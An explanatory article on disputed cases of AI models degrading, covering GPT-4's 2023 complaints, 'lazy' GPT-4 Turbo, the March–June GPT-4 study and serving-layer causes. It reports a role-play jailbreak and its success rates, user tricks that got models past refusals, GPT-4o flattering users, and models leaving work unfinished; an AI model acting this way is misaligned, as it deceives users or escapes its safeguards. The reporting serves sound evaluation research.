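# Disputed cases of AI models getting worse, in general or on particular topics

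## What it means to say that a model got worse

Since 2023, users and researchers have repeatedly claimed that an AI model got worse after its release, or that it does worse on certain subjects than its general ability would suggest. These are large language models, programs that produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Most people use them through a company's servers, and the company can change what runs on them without telling anyone. Degradation means a fall in the quality of a model's answers, compared with either its earlier answers or its answers on comparable topics. Users often say "nerfing" instead, which accuses the company of deliberately weakening a model it was already selling, usually without saying so.

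A model can seem to get worse because of how it was tested, or its maker can limit it on purpose. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, went from recognising 97.6 percent of a set of prime numbers to 2.4 percent within a few months in 2023. That drop was largely a product of the test. A critique, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, found that neither version had usually been checking the numbers at all. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, intentionally limited Claude Fable 5. In June 2026 it wrote in the model's documentation that safeguards invisible to the user would make the model less effective at helping to build frontier language models (quoted in Willison 2026).

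### Where a change can enter

An answer depends on much more than the model, which consists of weights, the numbers set by training. A company can change the weights by training the model further and still keep the old name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025, found that it flattered users and fed their doubts and anger, and began to withdraw it three days later. Willison (2025) noted that the GPT-4o in ChatGPT had by then gone through five major updates, all under the same name. Developers who want a more stable model can request a snapshot, a dated version that is supposed to stay unchanged, although in 2023 OpenAI kept each snapshot available for only a few months.

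Everything else can change while the weights stay the same. One example is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator places before the user's message. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, asking for shorter answers. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the line lowered performance by 3 percent on one of the evaluations the company ran afterwards.

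Reasoning effort is a setting for how much a model works through a problem before it answers, and a company can lose it by accident. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, described a test of gpt-oss-120b, a model with open weights, meaning that anyone can download and inspect them. The testing firm Artificial Analysis sent the same competition mathematics to several companies that host the model, 32 times each, with effort set to high. Six hosts reached a median of 93.3 percent; Microsoft's Azure reached 80. Azure was running an old version of its serving software, which ignored the effort setting and treated every request as medium. After Microsoft fixed this, Azure scored 93.3 percent as well. (The lowest host in the test, at 36.7 percent, sells compressed versions of models, so there the weights themselves had probably changed.)

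Routing means sending a request to an automatically chosen model or server, and fallback is routing to a weaker model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, which the company reserves for vetted partners. The two models differ in their safeguards, some of which pass requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that a routing fault in August 2025 sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts, which made the answers worse.

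The harness, the software around a model that manages its tools, memory and instructions (Claude Code, for example), can matter more than any of these settings. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, on this benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, Astra scored 62.7 percent in a harness that carries forward only the notes the model selects, and 99.9 percent in one that preserves its reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that even with reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7 percent in the richer harness, 34 points above its score at maximum effort in the plainer one. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had reported a similar effect for a previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

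The hardware and software that do the arithmetic can also change a model's answers. Language models normally pick each token partly at random, but a developer can set the "temperature" to zero, which makes the model always pick the most probable token. Even then, the same prompt often gives different answers. Computers round when they add numbers of very different sizes, so the order of addition matters: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. When two candidate tokens are nearly tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the answers diverge from that token on.

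In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, researchers asked an open-weight Qwen model for a text about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the researchers switched to software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. The effect of batch size is erratic. In a smaller trial in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a batch of 8 changed the answer from the 58th token on, but batches of 32 and 128 did not change it. The number format matters too. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) got different outputs from the same model, prompt and hardware by switching between two 16-bit formats.

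These differences can affect test scores. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. For one small reasoning model on a hard mathematics exam, the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 set-ups was about 9 percentage points in a common 16-bit format and zero in a 32-bit format. On a larger set of mathematics problems, the same model's accuracy in the 16-bit format varied by only about 1 point. Rounding of this kind makes scores vary rather than lowering them overall. But a tester who runs a short exam once before and once after an alleged change could record a fall of several points when only the machines, or the load on them, had changed.

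So we learn rather little about a hosted model from its name alone. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) define a hosted model by eight things, including the provider, the amount of text it accepts and the time of measurement, and conclude that "model name is not a sufficient operational unit". They work for a company that routes requests between hosts, and they measured price, speed and compatibility more directly than the quality of answers. The gpt-oss scores do support their narrower point that a model's name is not enough.

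### What a model can do and what it does

A model's capabilities are what it can do when properly prompted, and its behaviour is what it does by default. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* based its argument on this distinction. A model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, the long and expensive first stage, which companies never repeat. Fine-tuning, the cheaper training that follows, can bring out a capability or suppress it. On that view, a model's behaviour should change considerably while its capabilities stay the same. This account fits the chatbots of 2023 better than later models, which companies train heavily on reasoning after the first stage, but the distinction still holds. A refusal (an answer that declines the task, including a canned reply that avoids the question) is a behaviour, and if the model answers once the user rewords the request, it already had the capability.

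A change in behaviour can still cause harm. People learn how to prompt a particular model, as the computer scientist Kathy McKeown told Scientific American, and have to rewrite their prompts when it changes. A program built on the old behaviour may stop working. Degradation therefore includes worse default behaviour, and a user who complains of it can be right even if the model has lost no capabilities. But the user can't infer from the worse behaviour that the model has lost an ability. To show that, a tester has to try several reasonable prompts and see them all fail.

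### Deliberate, incidental or illusory

A reported decline in a model is deliberate if someone intended it, incidental if it was a side effect or a fault, and illusory if the model did not get worse. The decline caused by misrouted Sonnet 4 requests was incidental. Those who doubted the complaints about GPT-4 most often said the decline was illusory, because people who use a chatbot more notice more of its limitations.

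It is hard to show that a reported decline is illusory, because a test that finds no decline may not have measured what got worse. Anthropic's own evaluations missed the faults of August 2025, and in spring 2026 they again failed at first to reproduce problems that users were reporting and that turned out to be real.

Whether a company deliberately made a model worse involves three separate questions: whether it intended the change, whether it intended the loss of quality, and whether it hid what it had done. On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because at high effort reasoning sometimes took so long that the program seemed to have frozen. The company clearly intended the change. Its tests had shown slightly weaker results at medium effort, and it accepted that loss in exchange for speed. It also explained the new default in a message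 inside the product. Someone who calls this nerfing is right that the change was intended but wrong that it was hidden. Whether Anthropic intended the loss of quality depends on whether knowingly accepting a loss counts as intending it. In its account of the change, Anthropic wrote that "we never intentionally degrade our models", which is true only if accepting a loss does not count as intending it.

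The company also added the line asking for shorter answers deliberately, but it did not expect the harm, because several weeks of testing had shown no loss. A change can also be partly secret. Anthropic published the original limit on Fable 5 in a public document of more than 300 pages, but a user whose request triggered the limit would have seen no sign of it.

### How much of a fall belongs to one topic

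The claim that a model got worse over time requires a comparison with its earlier performance, and the claim that it is weak on a topic requires one with matched questions on other topics. A model that has refused to discuss some political event since its release is weaker on that event than on others, but it has not got worse.

Sometimes the claim combines the two: the model got worse, and mostly on one subject. To test it one needs control tasks, which resemble the topic tasks in length, format and difficulty but concern other subjects. The fall specific to the topic is then

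(topic before − topic after) − (control before − control after).

Suppose a model's score on a topic drops from 80 to 65 percent, while its score on the control tasks drops from 80 to 78 percent. The topic score fell by 15 points and the control score by 2, so 13 points of the drop are specific to the topic. The 2 points that both share could come from anything that affects the whole service, such as lower reasoning effort. Testers who have no earlier scores can do the same subtraction with scores measured without and with a trigger word, a word irrelevant to the task that they add to see whether the answer changes.

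The result depends on how well the controls match the topic questions. If the topic questions are harder, a general cut in reasoning effort may lower their scores more and look like a topic-specific fall. The result also depends on sample size. Still using invented numbers, if each of the four scores comes from 200 separate questions, each answered once, the standard error of the 13-point figure is about 6, and a 95 percent interval runs from roughly 1 to 25. With 50 questions per score, the standard error doubles to about 12, and the result is very weak evidence.

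Even a precise figure of 13 points would not show whether anyone intended the change. The same scores could result from a rule against the topic, a filter that mistakes harmless questions for dangerous ones, or fine-tuning meant to make a model safer. McKeown suggested the last of these, as a guess, for GPT-4's change on prime numbers. Companies don't always explain changes when asked. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks over more than four months on 189 endpoints, the addresses at which developers reach a hosted model. The checks found 37 suspected changes. When the researchers asked two hosting companies, Lambda and Nebius AI, about earlier suspected changes, both replied that they could not share details.

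The disputes over degradation have drawn on very different kinds of evidence, which could in principle show different things.

| Evidence | What it could show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Users' impressions and home-made tests | That many people noticed a change at about the same time | Whether answers fell or expectations rose |
| The same test on two dated versions | A difference in behaviour on those tasks | Whether capability fell; why |
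| Logs of working sessions | When patterns of work changed, and how | Which layer changed; whether the tasks changed too |
| A company's own incident report | The layer, the cause and the dates | Whether the account is complete |
| Statistical tests of a served model | That the outputs changed | Whether they got worse; why |
| Question sets, read with regulations and open weights | A weakness on a topic, a possible motive, and whether the weights carry it | Who chose it, and at what stage |
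| A trigger word in an unrelated task | The effect of that word on quality | Whether anyone planned the effect |
| Limits that a company has written down | That the company intended a restriction | How strongly and how accurately it works |
| A model's admissions, or audits by rival models | Leads that someone can check | Nearly everything, until someone checks them |

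## Users' impressions and home-made tests: the "lazy" GPT-4 of 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and by the end of May many users were saying that it had got worse. In *Is it just me or GPT-4's quality has significantly deteriorated lately?*, a post that received 947 points on the programmers' forum Hacker News, behnamoh wrote that GPT-4 was now much faster, but its code had more bugs and its answers had less depth. Another user replied that it used to solve fairly complex coding problems easily and now struggled to change two lines in a ten-line block of web-page styling. People looked for signs that OpenAI had swapped the model, such as the GPT-4 logo in ChatGPT turning from black to purple. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI comments on reports of GPT-4 performance loss* (2023), some took the faster text to mean that OpenAI was using less computation for the model.

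Several people in the thread suspected that OpenAI was saving money. They argued that a subscription of 20 dollars a month could never have paid for the original GPT-4, so the company had quietly replaced it with something cheaper. Others thought OpenAI was struggling to serve so many customers at once. A third group blamed safety training. One commenter described a talk by someone at Microsoft who had worked with early versions of GPT-4 and had asked each one to draw a unicorn in a graphics language. The drawings improved at first, then got worse once OpenAI began to train the model for safety. This second-hand account is about versions from before the release, so it suggests that safety training can make a model less capable at some things, but not that this happened again in May.

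### What OpenAI's staff denied

Around the start of June, OpenAI's Logan Kilpatrick, who worked with outside developers, responded to the complaints. "The API does not just change without us telling you," he wrote. "The models are static there." The API is the interface through which developers' programs send requests to a model. Kilpatrick told users that ChatGPT, by contrast, was "always changing", though he used it for hours a day and had seen no decline. Willison (2023), a software developer who follows these models closely, noticed that the official statement left out ChatGPT, which he suspected got updates far more often. Conflicting reports about GPT-4 from API developers and ChatGPT subscribers could therefore both be accurate.

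Peter Welinder, OpenAI's vice president of product, went further on 13 July. "No, we haven't made GPT-4 dumber," he wrote, adding that each new version was smarter than the last. He hypothesized that people who use a model more heavily start to notice faults they had missed. He also asked for examples. The Decoder's *OpenAI: "No, we haven't made GPT-4 dumber"* (2023) reported that he attributed one of them, a question GPT-4 answered correctly only on the second attempt, to a bug.

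Welinder denied that GPT-4 had got worse but not that it had changed, and a new version can be better on average yet worse at the one task a subscriber pays for. OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4 that June, but the complaints had started at least two weeks before the date in its name, so it can't explain them unless ChatGPT was already running something similar. Users couldn't check, because OpenAI did not publish what it changed in ChatGPT. In July Willison said that he still doubted the decline, but that the lack of release notes might be the bigger story.

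### One sceptic's before and after

The blog post *Yeah, GPT-4 Got Worse* compares answers to a batch of trivia questions that one user put to GPT-4 in March and to ChatGPT again in June. He had previously argued on Reddit that the novelty had simply worn off. When asked for events in Italian history from years divisible by five, the March model gave ten, of which he marked seven correct, and the June model gave thirteen, of which he marked four correct. He also asked how many polygons the 1996 video game Quake could draw per frame. The March answer was 200 to 400, which is about right, while the June answer was four times as long and contained no usable figure. He thought the June answer might be better only on a logic puzzle about burning ropes, which both answers got wrong.

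He changed his mind. His test is better than it looks in one respect, because he asked the June model several times and for some questions reported its best answer, which favours June. But he marked the answers himself, knowing which month each came from, and he asked only a handful of questions. Even on the Italian list, a gap as wide as seven out of ten against four out of thirteen would come up by chance about one time in ten. The most suggestive evidence is the style of the June answers, which were wordier, hedged more and kept mentioning the date of the model's last update. That looks like a change in behaviour, and it is little evidence either way on whether the model had lost the knowledge.

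### How an unchanged model can seem worse

Welinder's hypothesis is one of several ordinary reasons why people might see a decline that isn't there. As the novelty fades, someone who was amazed that a program could write code at all may become annoyed that the code has bugs. Users who come to trust a model also give it longer and harder tasks. When OpenAI acknowledged complaints in December, one person asked in reply whether people were just using GPT-4 for a wider range of tasks.

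Chance also produces many impressions of decline. Suppose a model answers 80 percent of a user's questions correctly, and the user asks ten a week. Even if the model doesn't change, about 8 percent of such users will see at least three more failures in the second week than in the first. Among a million users, that is nearly 80,000 people with an honest impression that the model has got worse. About as many will see an equally large improvement, but they have little reason to post about it. When someone starts a thread with "is it just me?", the replies come mostly from people who have also noticed a decline.

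Users also rarely repeat a question word for word. *Can We Count on LLMs?* tested GPT-4 on simple tasks such as counting the items in a list or multiplying two numbers. Seemingly trivial changes in wording changed its accuracy by far more than random variation between answers could explain. A user who retypes a prompt from memory can therefore get a worse answer from the same model.

But that study measured the model, not its users, and neither Welinder nor Willison offered figures on how users' expectations or tasks had changed. A simple, direct test would be to give two groups of people the same frozen snapshot for a month, tell one group halfway through that the company has updated it, and see which group reports a decline.

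Another reason to doubt that fading novelty explained everything is that it should affect API users as much as ChatGPT users. Yet The Decoder noted in July that people who complained often described a difference between the two products, and ChatGPT was the one that OpenAI kept adjusting.

Later cases also lend some support to the complaints of 2023. Users complained in similar ways about the answers of Claude Sonnet 4 in August 2025 and of Claude Code in spring 2026. The same ordinary reasons could have explained those complaints away, but both times there were real faults. These cases make it more likely that a large wave of complaints reflects a real problem, though they can't show that the wave of May 2023 did. A comparison of GPT-4's March and June versions by the researchers Chen, Zaharia and Zou provides better evidence for that summer.

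### A model that would not finish the job

On 6 November 2023 OpenAI introduced GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-4 that could take in much longer texts. Within weeks users had a new complaint, which was more about unfinished work than wrong answers. Science Times (2023) described a user who got an incomplete answer from ChatGPT the day after Thanksgiving, with a suggestion that he fill in the remaining data himself. Programmers received code with gaps marked by comments such as "add logic here". Van der Watt (2023) wrote in *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* that ChatGPT sometimes explained how to do a task instead of doing it. People called the model lazy, and some again blamed safety training.

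OpenAI accepted the complaint this time. On 8 December, OpenAI (2023) wrote from ChatGPT's account on X, "We haven't updated the model since Nov 11th, and this certainly isn't intentional," and added that it was looking into a fix. When users asked how the model could change without an update, the company replied that the model had not changed itself. It said that differences in behaviour could be subtle and might affect only some prompts, so customers and staff could take a long time to notice them. The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4* also reports that the company described training as an "artisanal, multi-person effort", in which two runs on the same data can produce models that differ in personality, refusal rates and test scores.

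The Decoder took the date in OpenAI's statement to refer to GPT-4 Turbo, which was then five days old. The statement rules out a later change to that model, but the model may have been lazier than its predecessor from the start. The complaints followed the launch of GPT-4 Turbo, so they are compatible with the statement.

Users soon found that they could often get the model to complete tasks that it declined or cut short by default. One told ChatGPT that he had no fingers and needed the whole answer written out. Fortune (2024) reported that when ChatGPT said it could not browse the internet, a user typed "yes you can", and ChatGPT then browsed it.

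*Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* measures this laziness on 89 tasks, each of which asks the model to reorganise some Python code. It comes from the developers of aider, a programming assistant that sends code to a language model and applies the edits it returns. They chose tasks that tended to bring out the laziness. With aider's usual edit format, the November version of GPT-4 Turbo completed only 20 percent of the tasks and left lazy comments in 12. When the developers asked for "unified diffs", a standard format that lists the lines to remove and the lines to add, the laziness fell to about a third. The model was the same in both cases, so much of its laziness depended on the edit format requested. These scores cover only one version and don't show that it was lazier than the GPT-4 of the summer.

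### The winter break test

Meanwhile, a stranger explanation had caught on. Perhaps GPT-4 had learned from human writing to slow down in December and put off big projects until the new year, as people do. Operators often put the current date in the system prompt, so the date could be available to the model.

Rob Lynch, a developer, tested the idea on 11 December, and Willison reproduced his post in full. Lynch used the API to give GPT-4 Turbo a single coding task, which was to implement some machine learning without existing libraries. He told the model in one system prompt that it was May and in another that it was December, and collected 477 answers with each. The May answers averaged 4,298 characters and the December answers 4,086, a difference of 212, or about 5 percent. He compared them with a t-test, which compares the difference between two averages with the random variation in the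 data, and reported p < 2.28 × 10⁻⁷. If the date made no difference, a gap that large would be expected less than once in four million such experiments.

A day later Ian Arawjo, a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard, wrote that he still could not reproduce the result "at N=240". He thought this was because Lynch had used a t-test, which assumes that the data follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The lengths of the answers did not follow one, so he argued that Lynch should not have used that test. He concluded that ChatGPT had no "seasonal affective disorder". Van der Watt adds that Arawjo ran a test suited to such data and found no difference in length.

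This objection is weaker than it sounds. A t-test compares averages, and averages of several hundred answers follow a bell curve quite closely even when the individual lengths don't, unless a few answers are enormously long. Showing that the choice of test produced Lynch's result would have required running a more suitable test on Lynch's 954 answers, and Van der Watt does not report that Arawjo did this.

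Sample size may explain more. Lynch's figures imply that answer lengths had a standard deviation of about 630 characters. Arawjo did not specify whether he collected 240 answers per month or 240 in total. If December really did shorten answers by 212 characters, a repeat with 240 per month would detect it about 96 percent of the time, at the usual threshold of p < 0.05, so his failure to find it would be substantial evidence against a general effect. With 240 in total, or 120 per month, the detection rate would be about 74 percent, and his failure would be weaker evidence. A smaller repeat, which Ximalaya Technology Team's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?* credits only to "another user", had 80 answers per month and got p ≈ 0.089. A sample that small would miss an effect of Lynch's size nearly half the time.

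A bigger problem than Lynch's choice of test is that he compared only two months, on one task. Small changes of wording can shift GPT-4's results considerably, so swapping May for any other month might have changed the length by 5 percent, and he did not try June or October. He also did not say whether he alternated the two prompts or collected all the May answers first, in which case a difference between servers could have affected the results. His very small p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation for the difference between these two sets of answers, but it can't show that December caused it.

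The test also measured the length of answers, but people were angry about missing code, and an answer that is 5 percent shorter may still be complete. The winter break explanation fits poorly with the timing too, because the laziness lasted into spring.

### The fix, and what it left open

On 25 January 2024 OpenAI released a new preview of GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) describes it as more thorough than the previous preview at tasks like writing code, and as "intended to reduce cases of 'laziness'". In early February Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said that GPT-4 should now be much less lazy. But aider's *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version* reports that the new preview did worse than earlier versions of GPT-4 on its laziness tasks. Aider's *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision is a step backwards for coding* (2024) reports that the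 next release, in April, scored below every previous GPT-4 model on the tool's code-editing tests and was much more prone to lazy coding than the previews.

Both accounts may be accurate. OpenAI published no figures with its claim and may have measured a wide range of ordinary requests, while aider's developers had picked a narrow set of tasks to provoke the fault. But if a programmer using aider had complained in February that the fix had made things worse, aider's benchmark would have supported the complaint.

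The laziness was real. OpenAI acknowledged it and tried to train it away, and outsiders could produce it on demand. It probably began with GPT-4 Turbo, but the evidence for this is the timing of the complaints, and nobody outside OpenAI could rerun the October version of ChatGPT to compare.

The evidence best supports the view that the laziness was unintended, though that evidence is largely OpenAI's word. The usual suspicion is that OpenAI wanted shorter answers to save computing costs. That makes some sense for ChatGPT, where subscribers pay a flat fee, but GPT-4 Turbo was also lazy on the API, where OpenAI charges for each token the model writes. Cost may have played a less direct part. The Decoder mentions a hypothesis that OpenAI had distilled GPT-4 Turbo, training a smaller and cheaper model to imitate a larger one, and that some ability was lost in the process. The hypothesis was meant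 to explain weaker scores on some coding benchmarks, not unfinished answers. If it also explained the laziness, the laziness would have been an accidental result of choosing a cheaper model, but OpenAI never gave a cause.

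## Repeating a test on dated versions: GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Users who complained about ChatGPT in May 2023 could not put the same questions to the version they remembered. Developers could send identical questions to two versions of GPT-4, because on 13 June OpenAI released a new one through its API and kept the original available under a dated name. OpenAI explained in *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) that programs that requested "gpt-4" would move to the new version on 27 June, while those that requested "gpt-4-0314" would keep the one from March.

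Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT’s Behavior Changing over Time?*, did this with GPT-4 and with GPT-3.5, an older and cheaper model. The three computer scientists, from Stanford and Berkeley, posted a first version of their paper on 18 July, with four tasks, and a revised one in October, with eight. They left the system prompt at its default and set the temperature to 0.1, so randomness played little part in the answers. These are the revised results for GPT-4:

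| Task | Questions | What counted as a success | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saying whether a number is prime | 1,000 | Correct answer | 84% | 51% |
| Counting "happy numbers" | 500 | Exact count | 84% | 35% |
| Sensitive questions | 100 | A direct answer | 21% | 5% |
| Opinion-poll questions | 1,506 | An answer | 98% | 22% |
| Questions that need several Wikipedia passages | 7,405 | Exact match | 1% | 38% |
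| Easy programming problems | 50 | Code accepted exactly as sent | 52% | 10% |
| US medical licensing exam | 340 | Correct answer | 87% | 82% |
| Visual puzzles | 467 | Exact match | 25% | 27% |

GPT-4 scored lower in June than in March on six tasks and higher on two. This tally means little because the tests were scored on such different things.

### Five hundred prime numbers

The study became famous for one result in its first version. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether numbers such as 17077 were prime, and told it to think step by step and then answer yes or no. A prime number can be divided only by 1 and itself, and other whole numbers above 1 are composite. GPT-4 answered 488 of 500 questions correctly in March (97.6 percent) and 12 in June (2.4 percent).

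*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, points out that all 500 numbers were prime, so the correct answer was always yes.

A model's score on such a test depends on how often it answers "prime" when the number is prime (call this p) and how often it answers "prime" when the number is composite (q). If a share s of the numbers are prime, then

accuracy = s × p + (1 − s) × (1 − q).

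In the first version s was 1, so the accuracy was p, and q made no difference. A program that always answered "prime" would have scored 100 percent, and one that always answered "composite" would have scored 0 percent. If the researchers had added 500 composites, both programs would have scored 50 percent. Any model that answers without regard to the number has p equal to q, so its balanced accuracy is 50 percent whatever p is. If GPT-4 had merely gone from guessing "prime" 97.6 percent of the time to guessing it 2.4 percent of the time, its accuracy would have fallen from 97.6 to 2.4 percent on the first test but stayed at 50 percent on a balanced one.

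Narayanan and Kapoor tested this by giving the models 500 composite numbers, and called all four models "equally awful". The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". GPT-3.5 had switched the other way, which explains why it seemed to improve on the all-prime test, from 7.4 to 86.8 percent.

They also examined the March version's apparent reasoning. For 19997, it listed every prime that might divide the number, stated without doing any of the divisions that none of them did, and concluded that 19997 was prime. Kapoor later speculated, in comments to Scientific American, that OpenAI might have fine-tuned the model on fewer primes and more composites after March, which would have changed its default answer from yes to no.

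### Why the balanced test still showed a fall

For the revised paper, Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers to the test, so a model that guesses should score about 50 percent. The June version scored 51.1 percent, but the March version scored 84.0 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that all the versions were equally bad.

On the primes alone, the March version still scored 97.6 percent and the June version 2.4 percent. On the composites, the June version scored 99.8 percent, as one would expect if it called almost every number composite. The March version scored 70.4 percent, although Narayanan and Kapoor had found it wrong on almost all of the composites they tested.

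The prompts probably don't explain this, because Narayanan and Kapoor reran the published experiment and also saw the June version ignore the instruction to think step by step. But they used much harder composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from the composites between 1,000 and 20,000. About 67 percent of those end in an even digit or a 5, so the last digit is enough to show they aren't prime. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes and excluded any number with a factor below 30 to prevent this kind of shortcut.

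Imagine a program that looks only at the last digit. It answers "composite" if the number ends in an even digit or a 5, and "prime" otherwise. Its scores would be close to those of the March version whatever the mix of numbers:

| Numbers tested | Always "composite" | Last digit only | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes only | 0% | 100% | 98% | 2% |
| Random composites only | 100% | 67% | 70% | 100% |
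| Half of each | 50% | 84% | 84% | 51% |
| All numbers from 1,000 to 20,000 | 89% | 71% | 73% | 89% |

The first three rows for GPT-4 come from counts that Chen and colleagues published. The last row is a weighted average of the first two, and it shows the June version doing better than the March version, the reverse of the headline result. Only about 11 percent of the numbers in this range are prime, so the June version would have given more correct answers on numbers picked at random, simply because it defaulted to "not prime."

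Chen and colleagues also picked eight numbers at random and read the March version's reasoning. They judged its logic mostly sound, since it reached the right conclusion in seven cases. But five of the eight numbers were prime, and two of the others ended in 0 and 5, so the last-digit program would have got the same seven right. The eighth was 4323. The March version wrote that dividing it by 3 gave "1441 with a remainder", although 3 × 1441 is 4323. It made the same mistake with 11, which also divides 4323 exactly, and concluded that the number was prime.

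Still, the March version sometimes attempted the divisions. When the researchers asked about 19997 a second time, it wrote out a quotient for each of the 33 odd primes up to 139, although several were wrong after the decimal point. The last-digit explanation fits the totals and the eight examples, and it would mean that both sets of results are correct, but it remains an inference. Chen and colleagues released all the answers, so anyone could test this explanation by sorting the composites by their smallest prime factor.

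### What the missing steps cost

Chen and colleagues put part of the fall down to the June version's failure to reason step by step when asked. Its average answer to the prime question was 3.9 characters long, about the length of "No" in square brackets. The March version's average was 638. To measure the effect, they asked the same questions with and without the instruction to think step by step:

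| Task | Instruction | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite | Without | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| Prime or composite | With | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Happy numbers | Without | 27.0% | 32.0% |
| Happy numbers | With | 83.6% | 35.2% |

On the prime question, the March version scored 8.6 points higher than the June version when the prompt didn't ask for steps and 32.9 points higher when it did. About three-quarters of the 32.9-point fall therefore appeared only when the prompt asked for steps.

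The happy-number test is better evidence because guessing is of little use on it. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. Thirteen is happy, because 1 + 9 = 10 and then 1 + 0 = 1. The model had to count the happy numbers in a short interval, such as 3904 to 3912. About a third of the intervals contained exactly one, so a program that always answered "one" would have scored about 33 percent. The June version answered "one" most of the time and scored 35.2 percent. The March version could not have reached 83.6 percent without doing much of the calculation.

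This task was not in the first version of the paper, so the critique did not address it. The result shows a real fall in the quality of default answers, because a developer who was used to asking for step-by-step reasoning would have lost 48 points on this task by moving to the June version. It doesn't show that the June version had lost the ability. Without the instruction, the June version did slightly better than the March version, and the comparison tested only one way of asking for steps. A prompt that required the model to write out the sum of squares for every number might have restored the score. On the prime question, even the March version's steps may have added little beyond checking the last digit.

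### Code that failed because of its wrapping

The coding test used 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a website for practising programming. The researchers told the model to produce only code and submitted its output unedited to the site's automatic judge. The judge accepted 52 percent of the March version's answers and 10 percent of the June version's.

The June version put three backticks and the word "python" before its code and three more backticks after it. Chat programs use these marks to display code in a separate box, but the marks aren't valid Python, so the judge rejected answers whose code was otherwise correct. Narayanan and Kapoor complained that the study had penalized the newer model for formatting meant to be helpful.

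In the revised paper, Chen and colleagues removed the extra text and submitted the code again. The March version's score stayed at 52 percent, and the June version's rose from 10 to 70. GPT-3.5, which had seemed to fall from 22 to 2 percent between March and June, instead rose from 46 to 48. The June version of GPT-4 therefore probably wrote better code than the March version, but if one treats their two scores as independent samples, a gap as large as the one between 26 and 35 correct answers out of 50 would arise by chance about 6 percent of the time.

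The failure still mattered to developers whose programs ran the model's code automatically. The June version had disobeyed an explicit instruction, and those programs would have suddenly stopped working, although someone reading the same answer in ChatGPT would have seen a neatly formatted box.

Strict formatting rules could also lower the March version's score. For the questions about Wikipedia passages, the researchers connected GPT-4 to LangChain, a toolkit for building programs around language models, which expected replies in a set format. In one example the March version correctly found that two politicians were both Democrats, but LangChain could not read its reply and returned an error. The rise from 1 to 38 percent on this task is therefore poor evidence that GPT-4's knowledge improved, just as the fall on code is poor evidence that its programming got worse.

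Chen and colleagues suspected that a general decline in following instructions lay behind many of the changes, so they tested for it separately. The largest fall, from 99.5 to 0.5 percent, was on an instruction to answer "yes or no" in square brackets. The June version used the brackets, but its score fell because it capitalized "Yes" and "No". It probably had become worse at following some other instructions. When the researchers told the model not to say "sorry" or mention that it was an AI, the March version complied 74 percent of the time and the June version 19 percent. The June version also did 24 points worse when it had to both remove quotation marks and add a comma to each word, although it followed each instruction separately about as well as before.

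### Sensitive questions

Only one of the four original tasks concerned particular subjects. For that task, Chen and colleagues wrote 100 questions that a model is not supposed to answer directly, such as a request for ways to make money while breaking the law, and labelled the responses by hand. GPT-4 answered 21 of them in March and 5 in June, a fall that is very unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-3.5 went from 2 to 8, a rise that could be due to chance.

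GPT-4 also explained itself less in June. When asked to explain why women are inferior, the March version refused with a paragraph about discrimination, and the June version wrote only that it couldn't assist. The average response shrank from 652 characters to 141. The researchers also repeated the questions inside a popular "jailbreak", a prompt that tells the model to play an amoral chatbot without filters. The March version answered 78 percent of them, and the June version 31 percent.

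Whether this was degradation depends on what one wants from the model. In the paper's summary chart, a higher score is better on every task, so a growing reluctance to help with crime looks like a loss of performance. In the text, Chen and colleagues describe the model as safer but say it explained its refusals less. Someone with a legitimate reason to ask might have found the June version less useful, but the study didn't test such cases.

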